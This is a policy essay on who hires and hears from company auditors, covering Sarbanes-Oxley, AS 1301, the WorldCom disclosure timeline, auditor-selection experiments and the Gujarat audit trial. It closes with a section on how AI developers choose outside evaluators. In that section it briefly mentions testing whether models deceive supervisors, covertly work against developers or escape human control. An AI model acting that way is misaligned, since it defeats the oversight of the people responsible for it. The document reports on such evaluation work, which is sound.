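A committee can choose the auditor and still learn little from the audit. At McKesson & Robbins, the auditors addressed their detailed report to the president, who was running the fraud. At Enron, the committee got a single page, while the lead partner kept a fuller version. The power to receive the findings is separate from the power to hire, so a committee can have it even if management does most of the hiring.

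### What the auditor must tell the committee

Section 301 requires the accounting firm to report directly to the audit committee. The SEC wanted the committee to be a forum, separate from management, where auditors could discuss their concerns candidly. Michael Cook, a former head of the accounting firm Deloitte who chaired the audit committees of Eli Lilly and Comcast, said management usually handled these communications before the Act. About five years after the Act, he told the magazine *CFO* that he had just reviewed one company's year-end results with the audit partners before speaking to its CFO. He said managers at some other companies told the committee it was in charge and then told the auditor, "You work for us".

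Section 204 of Sarbanes-Oxley sets a minimum for what the auditor must report to the audit committee. The list includes the company's critical accounting policies, alternative accounting treatments, and any important written communication between the auditor and management, such as a list of errors that management has not corrected. The committee therefore receives much of what the auditor writes to executives. The requirement doesn't cover a partner's private notes, such as David Duncan's on the Enron audit.

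The fuller list is in the PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012), an auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Among other things, the auditor should tell the committee about:

- disagreements with management that could be significant to the accounts, even if the two sides have since resolved them;
- errors that management corrected but might not have found without the audit, and errors it left uncorrected as too small to matter;
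- signs of bias in management's estimates, even when each estimate is reasonable on its own;
- delays, missing staff or unreasonable restrictions that made the audit harder;
- contentious matters on which the audit team sought advice from outside the team;
- concerns about accounting questions that management has taken to another accounting firm.

The auditor should also tell the audit committee about any significant issues it discussed with management while seeking the appointment. For example, if the CFO asked how it would treat a disputed sale, the auditor should report that conversation to the committee.

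The auditor can report orally or in writing but must keep a record, and must finish reporting before it issues its opinion. Management may present some of the material if the auditor takes part and confirms that the presentation was adequate. When time is short, the auditor can at first report only to the committee's chair.

Auditors don't always comply. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus Points a Lens on Audit Committee Communications* (December 2024) reported that its staff were still finding many deficiencies in these communications. A deficiency could mean that the auditor failed to warn the committee, or only that it failed to keep a record, which wouldn't have changed what the committee knew.

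Neither Section 301 nor AS 1301 requires auditors to meet the committee without management present, but private contact seems to be common anyway. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the more than 250 committee chairs the PCAOB interviewed in 2025 described regular contact with auditors outside formal meetings. Privacy only helps if the auditor has something to say and is willing to say it, and Andersen apparently was not willing in its private sessions with Enron's committee.

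### When the auditor finds an illegal act

For illegal acts, the auditor's duty can extend beyond the company. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, seven years before Sarbanes-Oxley, and it applies when an auditor comes across information suggesting that the company has broken the law. The steps are as follows:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, considers its possible effect on the accounts, including fines and damages.
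2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports to the full board if it reaches three conclusions: the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior management nor the board has seen to timely and appropriate remedies, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
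4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of the board's receiving that report, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice within the same day.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign as well, but it still has to send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. No private party can sue the auditor over what it says in a report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

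The law sets fixed deadlines only for the last two steps. It sets none for management to correct the problem, so a board that promises an investigation can probably delay the auditor's formal report for some time.

Auditors and boards rarely report to the SEC under this requirement. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), by the General Accounting Office (as Congress's audit agency was then called), found that the SEC had received 6 reports by December 1999 and 29 by May 2003, more than seven years after the requirement took effect. The SEC had brought enforcement actions against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business. The SEC still receives fewer than ten reports a year, according to its paperwork notice *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request;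 Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

The accountants' institute told GAO that the most likely reason for so few reports was that managers or directors usually take action once the auditor tells them about an illegal act. If so, reporting to the SEC works mainly as a threat, and we would expect few reports. But by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, and five of those auditors had accepted suspensions of one to ten years. Seven alleged failures that the SEC happened to catch is a lot compared with 29 reports, so some auditors probably stayed silent when they had a duty to report.

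### WorldCom, 12 to 25 June 2002

WorldCom, a large telephone company, paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. It should have deducted these "line costs" from its profit at once, but its CFO, Scott Sullivan, had staff move $3.852 billion of them into asset accounts during 2001 and early 2002, which spread the cost over later years. When WorldCom (2002) announced that it would restate its accounts, it admitted that it would have reported a loss for 2001 without these transfers.

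The company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries. On 11 June, Sullivan asked her to put off the review until the third quarter. The next day she went to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee. WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2002) describes what happened next, though it gives several dates as approximate. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), from a later investigation by three new directors, adds accounts of some of the conversations.

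| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Cooper and a colleague tell Bobbitt about the transfers. He has her contact Farrell Malone, the partner at KPMG in charge of the outside audit. |
| 13 June | Cooper says the audit committee should hear the facts so far. Bobbitt and Malone think it too early to raise them at the next day's meeting. |
| 17 June | David Myers, the controller, tells the internal auditors that he has no support for the entries and will not create any. |
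| 19 June | Malone tells Sullivan that he disagrees with the accounting and that the committee must be told. Bobbitt briefs a second committee member and contacts the committee's lawyers. |
| 20 June | Sullivan asks Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week. Bobbitt refuses. The committee meets and gives Sullivan until 24 June to justify the transfers. |
| 21 June | The committee's lawyers and the chief executive brief the full board. |
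| 24 June | Andersen, the previous auditor, withdraws its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The committee decides to recommend a restatement. |
| 25 June | The board decides to restate the accounts and dismisses Sullivan. WorldCom tells the SEC that afternoon, and then the public. |

The finding took thirteen days to get from Bobbitt to the public, and eight of them passed before the committee met to discuss it. There were reasons to wait, since the internal auditors hadn't finished, an accusation against a CFO is serious, and KPMG had been WorldCom's auditor for less than a month. But the delay also gave Sullivan time. At a board meeting on 14 June, he told directors that the second-quarter accounts would be complex, with large charges of several kinds. He planned to write off the false assets among those charges, which could have hidden the fraud permanently. During that week, whether the finding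 went any further depended almost entirely on Bobbitt, a part-time director, continuing to support Cooper.

The committee also needed somebody to explain the finding. On 20 June Sullivan argued that WorldCom should match its costs with revenue that the network would earn later. Some of the non-accountants in the room found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG didn't understand the industry. Malone didn't change his position. He was well placed to disagree with Sullivan because KPMG hadn't audited the accounts in question and had no earlier opinion to defend. Bernard Ebbers, the domineering chief executive, had also resigned in April. Bobbitt might have found it harder to act with Ebbers still in charge and Andersen standing by its audit.

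WorldCom happened before Section 301, so it doesn't test the new rules, but it does show an independent committee acting within days once it had a clear finding. Before June 2002 the committee had received almost nothing. In February Andersen had told it, in answer to direct questions, that it had no disagreements with management and was comfortable with the company's accounting. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew about the transfers. But Andersen did not tell the committee that it privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, or that managers had repeatedly refused it access to the computerised ledger where Cooper's team later found the entries. AS 1301 now lists unreasonable restrictions by management among the things an auditor should report, though Beresford and colleagues thought Andersen should have reported its difficulties even then. The committee itself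 met for as little as three to five hours a year.

### Complaints from employees

Many WorldCom employees knew or suspected that the accounting was wrong. Some complained to their supervisors and a few refused to make entries, but before the spring of 2002 nobody took effective action to stop it. Staff in the finance department thought they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. Some avoided the internal auditors because they believed, mostly correctly, that internal audit reported to Sullivan.

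This arrangement was common. In a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors that *CFO* magazine reported in 2002, the CFO or controller approved the chief internal auditor's budget and performance at 47 percent of the companies that answered, while the board did so at only 2 percent. Cooper's colleague Glyn Smith told the magazine that internal audit needed to be independent of both the CEO and the CFO.

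Section 301 requires complaint procedures that let employees report concerns about accounting, internal controls and auditing confidentially and anonymously, without going through their managers. Research on how fraud is detected supports having such a channel. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not rely on investors, the SEC or auditors, the groups one might expect to uncover fraud.

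They also found that people were significantly more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to receive money. Section 301 offers employees no reward. Other provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley protect them from retaliation, but these gave little practical help at first. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* reports that only 3.6 percent of the whistleblowers who brought claims in the first three years won at the initial administrative stage, and 6.5 percent of those who appealed won. Some of the claims were no doubt weak. Still, an accountant at a company like WorldCom who read those figures would have had good reason to stay anonymous, and a committee can't easily question an anonymous source.

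### Findings that are already settled

Audit committee members seem to have become more willing to support the auditor in a dispute after the Act. DeZoort, Hermanson and Houston (2008), in *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments*, gave 372 audit committee members of public companies a case in which the auditor wanted to correct the accounts. Of these, 131 answered before Sarbanes-Oxley and 241 answered after it. Support for the correction was significantly higher in the later group, whose members also felt more responsible for resolving the issue and were more concerned about accurate, conservative reporting.

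The increase in support for the auditor came from members who were certified public accountants. This supports putting accountants on the committee, although the results on fraud and restatements are less encouraging. The members tested before and after the law were different people, and the second group had lived through Enron and WorldCom, so the scandals may have affected their views as much as the law did. It is also easier to support an auditor in an experiment than in front of a CFO one has worked with for years.

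Audit committee members' support for a correction also depends on how the auditor argues for it. In the 2003 experiment that supplied the earlier group, members were more likely to support a correction if the auditor had argued for it consistently than if the auditor had come to accept management's wish to avoid it. A related experiment, *Audit Committee Support for Auditors*, found more support when the auditor explained both the size of an error and its consequences, such as ending a run of rising profits.

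Auditors say they usually settle contentious questions with management before the committee hears about them. Jeffrey Cohen, one of the researchers who interviewed them, told *CFO* that auditors need a lot of information from management and want to keep the relationship good. Cook mostly approved of this arrangement. He wanted the committee to be a "court of last resort", and doubted that many committees could resolve an accounting dispute on their own. Under this arrangement, a committee might hear only about the few disputes that the auditor cared enough to pursue.

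AS 1301 partly answers this objection. Suppose an auditor thinks profit is overstated by $10 million, and management agrees to correct $4 million. The auditor should tell the committee about the $4 million if the error would probably have gone unnoticed without the audit, and should include the other $6 million in the list of uncorrected errors. The auditor should also report the disagreement if it could have been significant to the accounts, even though both sides are now satisfied.

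The exception is that a difference of opinion doesn't count as a disagreement if it rested on incomplete or preliminary information and the auditor resolved it by obtaining more facts. This is sensible, since many of an auditor's questions turn out to have good answers. But it also lets an auditor who wants to give way decide that management's latest explanation supplied the missing facts. The $6 million is then left off the list, and the committee never learns that there was a dispute. The rules also don't cover questions the auditor decided not to ask. A committee can reduce the problem by asking the auditor what changed its mind during the audit, which is harder to evade than a question about disagreements.

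### What the committee can do, and what the public sees

A committee that receives an unwelcome finding can make management correct the accounts, pay for a second opinion, or open an investigation, as WorldCom's did on 24 June when it hired the lawyer William McLucas. It can also ask the board to remove the executives responsible.

A company can dismiss its auditor over a dispute, but this tends to make the dispute public. Under the rules that GAO described in 2003, a company had five business days to report a change of auditor to the SEC on Form 8-K, a public filing. It had to disclose any disagreements with the departing auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in the last two financial years and since. It also had to disclose whether the auditor had warned that controls were inadequate or that the auditor could no longer rely on what management said. SEC staff reviewed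 all of these filings, about 2,800 in the 2002 financial year.

A committee that keeps the auditor and accepts management's view triggers no such disclosure. If the auditor agrees that an error is immaterial, the company can leave it uncorrected without disclosing it. In such cases the committee can keep a finding private, as executives could before 2002, and investors have to trust it to use that power better.

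Investors see the final accounts and the auditor's opinion on them, but they don't normally see the auditor's reports under Section 204, the list of uncorrected errors or the complaints from employees. Since 2019, auditors of larger companies have had to describe in their published reports any "critical audit matters", meaning material issues they discussed with the committee that required especially difficult judgment. Investors can therefore see which issues were difficult, but usually not whether management and the auditor disagreed about them.

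Reports to the SEC under Section 10A are also confidential, because they are meant to help the SEC enforce the law. Shareholders may learn of a report if the SEC later brings a case, but if the SEC closes the matter without formal action, they may never find out that the auditor reported a likely illegal act.

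## Appointment from outside the company: experiments and precedents

Section 301 moved the choice of auditor from one group inside the company to another. If auditors favour whoever hires them, it might be better to take the choice away from the company. But economic theory gives some reason to doubt that they do. Investors pay more for shares in a company whose accounts they trust, so managers who want to raise money cheaply should hire a strict auditor without being forced to. *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2020) describes this argument and explains that it often fails because scattered investors find it hard to tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and each gains little by trying.

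Comparisons between real companies can't easily settle the matter, but in an experiment researchers can decide who does the hiring.

### Laboratory markets

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up experimental markets with different rules about who could hire and fire the auditor. They could measure violations of independence directly, which nobody can do in a real audit. Auditors committed significantly fewer violations when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire them. Further analysis suggested that the markets produced more total value when there were fewer violations, so investors weren't simply gaining at the managers' expense.

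Investors in a laboratory experiment have little to do besides choose an auditor well. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire, 2019) tested an arrangement that requires less of investors. An independent third party hired the auditor in place of the manager, and the researchers told auditors explicitly that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly, even though the third party picked auditors at random. It was higher still when the selection also took each auditor's accuracy into account.

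Random selection gives careful auditors no more assignments than careless ones, so its success suggests that auditors do better work when they don't depend on managers. But some of the improvement may have come from telling auditors whom they worked for, which any company could do without changing who hires them. Selecting auditors by accuracy is harder outside the laboratory. Experimenters know the right answer, but a real appointing body might learn that an audit was wrong only years later, when the company restated its accounts or collapsed.

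### Choosing the auditor and paying it

In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés separated two powers that usually go together. In a social audit, an outsider checks whether a supplier behaves responsibly, for example towards its workers.

In each of six rounds, participants formed groups of two auditors and two firms. Each firm had either good or bad practices. Its auditor saw imperfect evidence of which, then reported the firm as good or bad. Every auditor earned a fee of 60 tokens. In one version of the experiment, firms neither chose nor paid their auditors. In another, firms paid the fee but were matched with auditors at random. In the third, firms paid, and one firm in each group also chose its auditor after seeing how often each candidate had given favourable reports. The auditor who worked for that firm had costs that were 50 tokens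 lower in the first study and 25 lower in the second, which gave auditors a reason to want to be chosen.

A purely selfish auditor whom firms can choose gains the following amount by giving a favourable report instead of an unfavourable one:

0.5(c2 − c1) + qp(2μ − 1)

Here c2 − c1 is the cost saving from being chosen, and μ is the probability, given the evidence, that the firm is good. If the report is wrong, the auditor has a 5 percent chance (q) of paying a penalty of 25 tokens (p). The first term is the value of staying attractive to firms. If every other auditor always reports favourably, an auditor who reports unfavourably loses an even chance of being chosen next time, which is worth 25 tokens in the first study. The second term, the effect of the penalty, is never more than 1.25 tokens in either direction, so a selfish auditor would report every firm as good whatever the evidence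 showed. When firms can't choose their auditor, the first term disappears and the auditor does best by following the evidence.

The table shows how often auditors gave favourable reports.

| Role of the audited firm | First study | Second study | Second study, when the evidence pointed to bad practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% | 42% |
| Only paid | 60% | 64% | 20% |
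| Neither | 64% | 62% | 21% |

Auditors were much more honest than the formula predicts, since even those whom firms could choose gave unfavourable reports about a quarter of the time in the first study. But they were more lenient when firms could choose them, and payment alone made no detectable difference. In the second study, where being chosen was worth half as much, the result was weaker and the overall differences were not statistically significant. Auditors whom firms could choose were still significantly more lenient when the evidence gave the firm less than a one in three chance of being good, which is when leniency does the most harm.

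The lenient auditors don't seem to have deceived themselves. They were no more likely than the others to believe that the firm was good, and they gave the additional favourable reports when they thought the firm was probably bad. Gratitude may explain some of this, because the difference was concentrated among auditors who had got the better match or who said they felt an obligation to the firm.

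Firms rewarded leniency. Auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80 percent of the time got the better match in 65 percent of rounds, while stricter auditors got it in 34 to 42 percent. Something similar may happen in the real audit market. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite a study by Cowle and Rowe of American audit firms' local offices. Offices that reported even one serious weakness in a client's internal controls afterwards had slower client growth and 8 percent lower revenue.

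The experiment's participants were about 20 years old on average and risked only a trivial penalty for a false report, whereas a real auditor can face lawsuits or lose its licence. The finding on payment is also limited to a fixed fee that firms couldn't reduce, delay or refuse to pay. It suggests that an audited company can safely pay the auditor if somebody else chooses the auditor and sets the fee. This is roughly what Congress intended in Section 301, but Beck and Mauldin's evidence on long-serving CFOs suggests that managers often influence the fee anyway.

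### Experienced auditors who pushed back

One working paper, *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), reports a contrary result. Highly experienced auditors took part in one experiment and people who prepare company accounts in another. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring of auditors, but auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it.

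The auditors may have treated a powerful management as a warning sign and become more sceptical, as they were trained to do. This is a good reason not to assume that professionals respond to incentives in the same way as students. But managers who can choose their auditor can avoid the ones who push back, so the result doesn't show that managers should do the hiring. An experiment that assigns auditors to situations leaves out this selection. The firms in Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment could choose their auditors, and they picked the lenient ones.

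### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a new system of environmental audits (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that might pollute heavily to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules already included several safeguards that reformers have proposed for financial audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates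 for false reports.

Regulators, auditors and plants nonetheless agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants that told the researchers their audit fees reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

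1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

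Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a major air pollutant. The colleges' re-checks found that 59 percent did. For 73 percent of plants, auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. The re-checks put only 19 percent of plants in that range.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed the plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

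In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore can't explain the improvement, and the false reports came mainly from the incentives.

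About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came mostly from waste water and from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's use of the reports probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50 percent. The worst polluters therefore risked severe penalties from an honest audit, while plants slightly over the limit risked little, and better findings changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

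Inspecting plants more often seems to have achieved less. In another part of the project, recently retired staff of the regulator raised the number of inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. Preliminary results in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) showed more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution.

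The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new audit system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions and left out some of the plants' spending on pollution control. They also thought the gains might shrink over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### How much was due to appointment?

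Appointment was one of the four changes in Gujarat, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers expected some changes to fail on their own. A plant that can't choose its auditor but can set the price may pay too little for honest work. An auditor who gets a generous fee but faces no checks can pocket the money or share it with the plant. If plants choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency still win business, even with some checks.

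There is some evidence about one of the other parts, the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although actual pollution there seems to have been falling. The bonus started at all of these plants at once, so something else could have caused the jump, but reports from plants outside the new system showed no such change.

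The re-checks alone may also have improved reporting. Late in the experiment, the researchers began re-checking some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Audit firms that had just been re-checked then reported more accurately at other plants under the old system. These plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the prospect of a re-check seems to have improved reporting without any change in appointment. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it should make reformers cautious about attributing all of the experiment's gains to the change in appointment.

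The re-checks, in which a second engineer samples the same chimney ten days later, would be hard to copy in financial auditing because two honest accountants may value the same half-built power plant differently. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's business, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year when this takes a lot of time.

The CPA Journal's *The PCAOB as Third-Party Payer* (2019) drew on the Gujarat results to discuss whether the American audit regulator could pay auditors. Pensamiento and Valdés's results suggest that such a reform would achieve little if it changed only who paid the auditor. The regulator would also have to choose the auditor, or at least stop the company from doing so.

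Neither the laboratory markets nor the Gujarat experiment had a committee of the audited company's own board choose the auditor. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* compared strong and weak committees, but it measured what investors would recommend, not what auditors did. The experiments support taking the choice away from managers. A committee brings the same benefit only if managers lose control of the choice, and the studies of real hiring suggest they often keep it.

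### Letting shareholders choose

A shareholder vote is the closest real equivalent to Mayhew and Pike's markets. Dao, Raghunandan and Rama (2012) found that American companies that chose to let shareholders ratify the auditor paid higher audit fees and were less likely to restate their accounts later. Both results are consistent with the votes leading to more thorough audits, but companies that volunteer for a vote may also be better run in other ways.

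Shareholders who can only approve or reject a single candidate have little choice. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, proposed a stronger version of the shareholder vote in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*. The regulator would publish grades for auditors on a mandatory curve, so that it couldn't give every firm a good grade. Shareholders with, say, 10 percent of the company could then put a rival auditor to a vote. Coffee expected activist funds to do this to present themselves as the shareholders' champions. Large diversified funds could adopt a general policy of voting against auditors with poor grades.

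Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that this would be enough. Fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard need auditors too, usually from the Big Four, and may not want to antagonise them. The right auditor also depends on the industry, and a passive fund has little reason to pay for research on each company it invests in. Auditors might still try to please executives in the hope of later consulting work. If one shareholder controls the company, that shareholder will win the vote regardless of the grades.

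Their own proposal deals with this last problem by making controlling shareholders abstain, so the remaining investors would choose the auditor by majority. A shareholder would count as controlling if they held at least 30 percent of the votes or could appoint or remove most of the board. Investors acting together would count as one. The audit committee or the board would then negotiate the contract in good faith.

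This rule is sensible for a family company where the main danger is that the family will take money from the business. Minority investors need an auditor to watch the managers, while a controlling shareholder can get information directly. But minority investors know less about the company than the family does, so they may have to rely on the family's account of the candidates. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez acknowledge that minority investors can have conflicts of interest with audit firms, and suggest disclosure and, in severe cases, a ban on voting. Their rule would change little at companies with no controlling shareholder, where the danger comes from managers.

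### Appointment by a public body

A public body could choose auditors without asking thousands of shareholders to study the candidates. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), included appointment by a regulator among its possible reforms. The others ranged from having the government do the audits to abolishing the requirement for them. In Britain, Perendie's response to an official paper on the audit market quoted a proposal for an independent body to appoint company auditors in the public interest.

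Outside bodies already appointed some companies' auditors in 2013, when Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. In India, the Comptroller and Auditor General, the national government's auditor, appoints the accounting firms that audit majority state-owned companies. In South Korea, the financial regulator assigns auditors to some companies and decides whether they stay. While the assignment lasts, the company can't shop for a favourable opinion, and audit firms have no reason to bid below cost to win the work.

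These arrangements remove managers' power to reward a lenient auditor, but they make the independence of the appointing body much more important. In India the government owns the companies and also selects the Comptroller, so the system relies on the Comptroller's strong legal protection against removal. Audit firms would also have good reason to court any official who controlled a large share of their income. A captured appointing body could affect every company it covers, whereas a lenient audit committee affects only one.

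The Audit Commission, a public body, appointed English councils' auditors for many years, until the government closed it in 2015. Councils can now appoint their own, but nearly all have left the job to Public Sector Audit Appointments, a not-for-profit company set up by the Local Government Association. The company chooses the auditor and sets the fee, so a council's finance director can't replace an awkward auditor with a friendlier one.

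The audits have nonetheless run very late. By the deadline of 30 September 2023, auditors had finished work on only about 1 percent of local bodies' accounts for the previous financial year. Few firms wanted the work, specialists were scarce, and regulators were demanding more from each audit, so outside appointment does not explain all of the delay. But a review for the government by Tony Redmond had concluded in 2020 that fees were at least a quarter too low. In Gujarat the researchers set the fee high enough to cover the cost of honest work, and the English delays show what can happen when an appointing body sets it too low. In December 2024 the government announced plans for a new public body, the Local Audit Office, which would take over the appointments.

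A public body that chose auditors for large companies would also have few firms to choose from. According to Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, the Big Four audited 97 percent of the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies. Firms that already sold consulting to a company might be ineligible to audit it, which could leave two or three candidates. If the body assigned the work without competition, it would need another way to judge whether a fee was reasonable, and it might assign a company an auditor who knew little about its industry.

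The British government considered letting a planned new regulator appoint an auditor in certain circumstances but decided against it, according to IAS Plus' *Regulatory framework for audit committees*. It also rejected letting the regulator place an observer on a company's audit committee. Instead, it intended to let the regulator set minimum requirements for how committees appoint and oversee auditors, at first only for FTSE 350 companies.

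### Letting an insurer choose

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed letting somebody who would lose money from a bad audit choose the auditor. Under his plan, a company would buy insurance that compensated shareholders for losses caused by errors in its accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the amount of cover and the premium, so investors could see how risky the insurer considered the company's accounts.

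An insurer has a stronger reason to choose a strict auditor than a committee member or a public official does, because the insurer pays when the auditor misses something. It also has the staff and experience to judge risk, which scattered shareholders lack. Managers would have a reason to keep honest accounts even before the audit began, since a high published premium would warn investors.

But the insurer's interests match the shareholders' only up to the limit of the policy. If a company has $100 million of cover and a fraud could cost its shareholders $5 billion, the insurer has no reason to pay for the extra audit work that would protect the other $4.9 billion. After a loss, the insurer would also have reason to argue that the accounts were correct or that the policy didn't apply, so shareholders might wait years for their money. A company that the insurer thought too risky might get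 no cover, even though its shareholders would need a strict auditor more than most.

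## Who commissions and receives external evaluations of AI developers today

Leading AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, much as companies chose their own auditors before 2002. An external evaluation is a test or review of a developer's models or safety practices by people outside the company. An evaluator might check whether a new model can break into computers, deceive its supervisors or help somebody make a biological weapon. The evaluator might also judge whether the developer's own tests support the company's conclusions.

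These evaluations are much less standardised than financial audits. Accounting firms follow published standards and must give an opinion in a form that investors recognise. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that there were no technical standards for testing the most capable models. Evaluators therefore design their tests differently, and outsiders struggle to compare the results. Evaluators also don't have to reach an overall verdict. They can report how many hacking problems a model solved and leave readers to decide whether the model is safe to release.

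An AI developer that withholds information from an evaluator can usually still release its model, whereas a listed company that withholds records from its auditor may not get the opinion it needs to file its accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Developers that do share such information typically negotiate a separate contract each time, and the terms are rarely public. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would benefit from deeper access, but they also know these contracts first-hand.

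According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in outsiders to confirm the company's own tests, to test a model by different methods, or to supply expertise the company lacks. Supplying expertise is closer to consulting than to auditing. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit, but AI evaluators face no similar limits. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages such behaviour. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent that behaviour. This earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge of the company, but also some stake in the methods it helped develop.

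### Who chooses the evaluators and pays them

Much of the public detail concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said its outside testers included the British and American government institutes, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and how they might escape human control. OpenAI gave testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

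The developer usually decides whether to have an evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as engaging evaluators "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This may be sensible, since testing an early version of a model can reveal little about the final one. But this discretion also lets a company skip an evaluation when it is in a hurry or expects bad results, whereas a listed company can't skip its annual audit.

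OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside evaluators payment, as money or as free use of its models, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. METR's stated policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is also evaluating OpenAI, takes no fee for that work, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

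Refusing a fee may protect an evaluator's independence less than it seems to. In Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment, auditors became more lenient when firms could choose them, but payment alone made no detectable difference. An unpaid evaluator still wants the company to invite it back, because its research and reputation depend on access to models that outsiders can't normally see. If the experimental result applies to AI evaluations, the developer's power to choose its evaluator matters more than whether it pays them.

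There is some evidence against this worry. In August 2026 METR published a detailed report on an incident that had embarrassed OpenAI, and in November OpenAI announced two more assessments with METR. An evaluator funded by donors also has a reputation for independence to protect. But by November OpenAI was under pressure from the White House and at least one senator to accept outside scrutiny. Without that pressure, it might have had less reason to keep working with a well-known critic.

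Evaluators are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum noted that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the field had no settled way of paying for them. Scarcity gives the established evaluators some bargaining power, because a developer that drops METR can't easily find an equally credible replacement. It also means the same few organisations evaluate several competing developers.

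### Testing by governments

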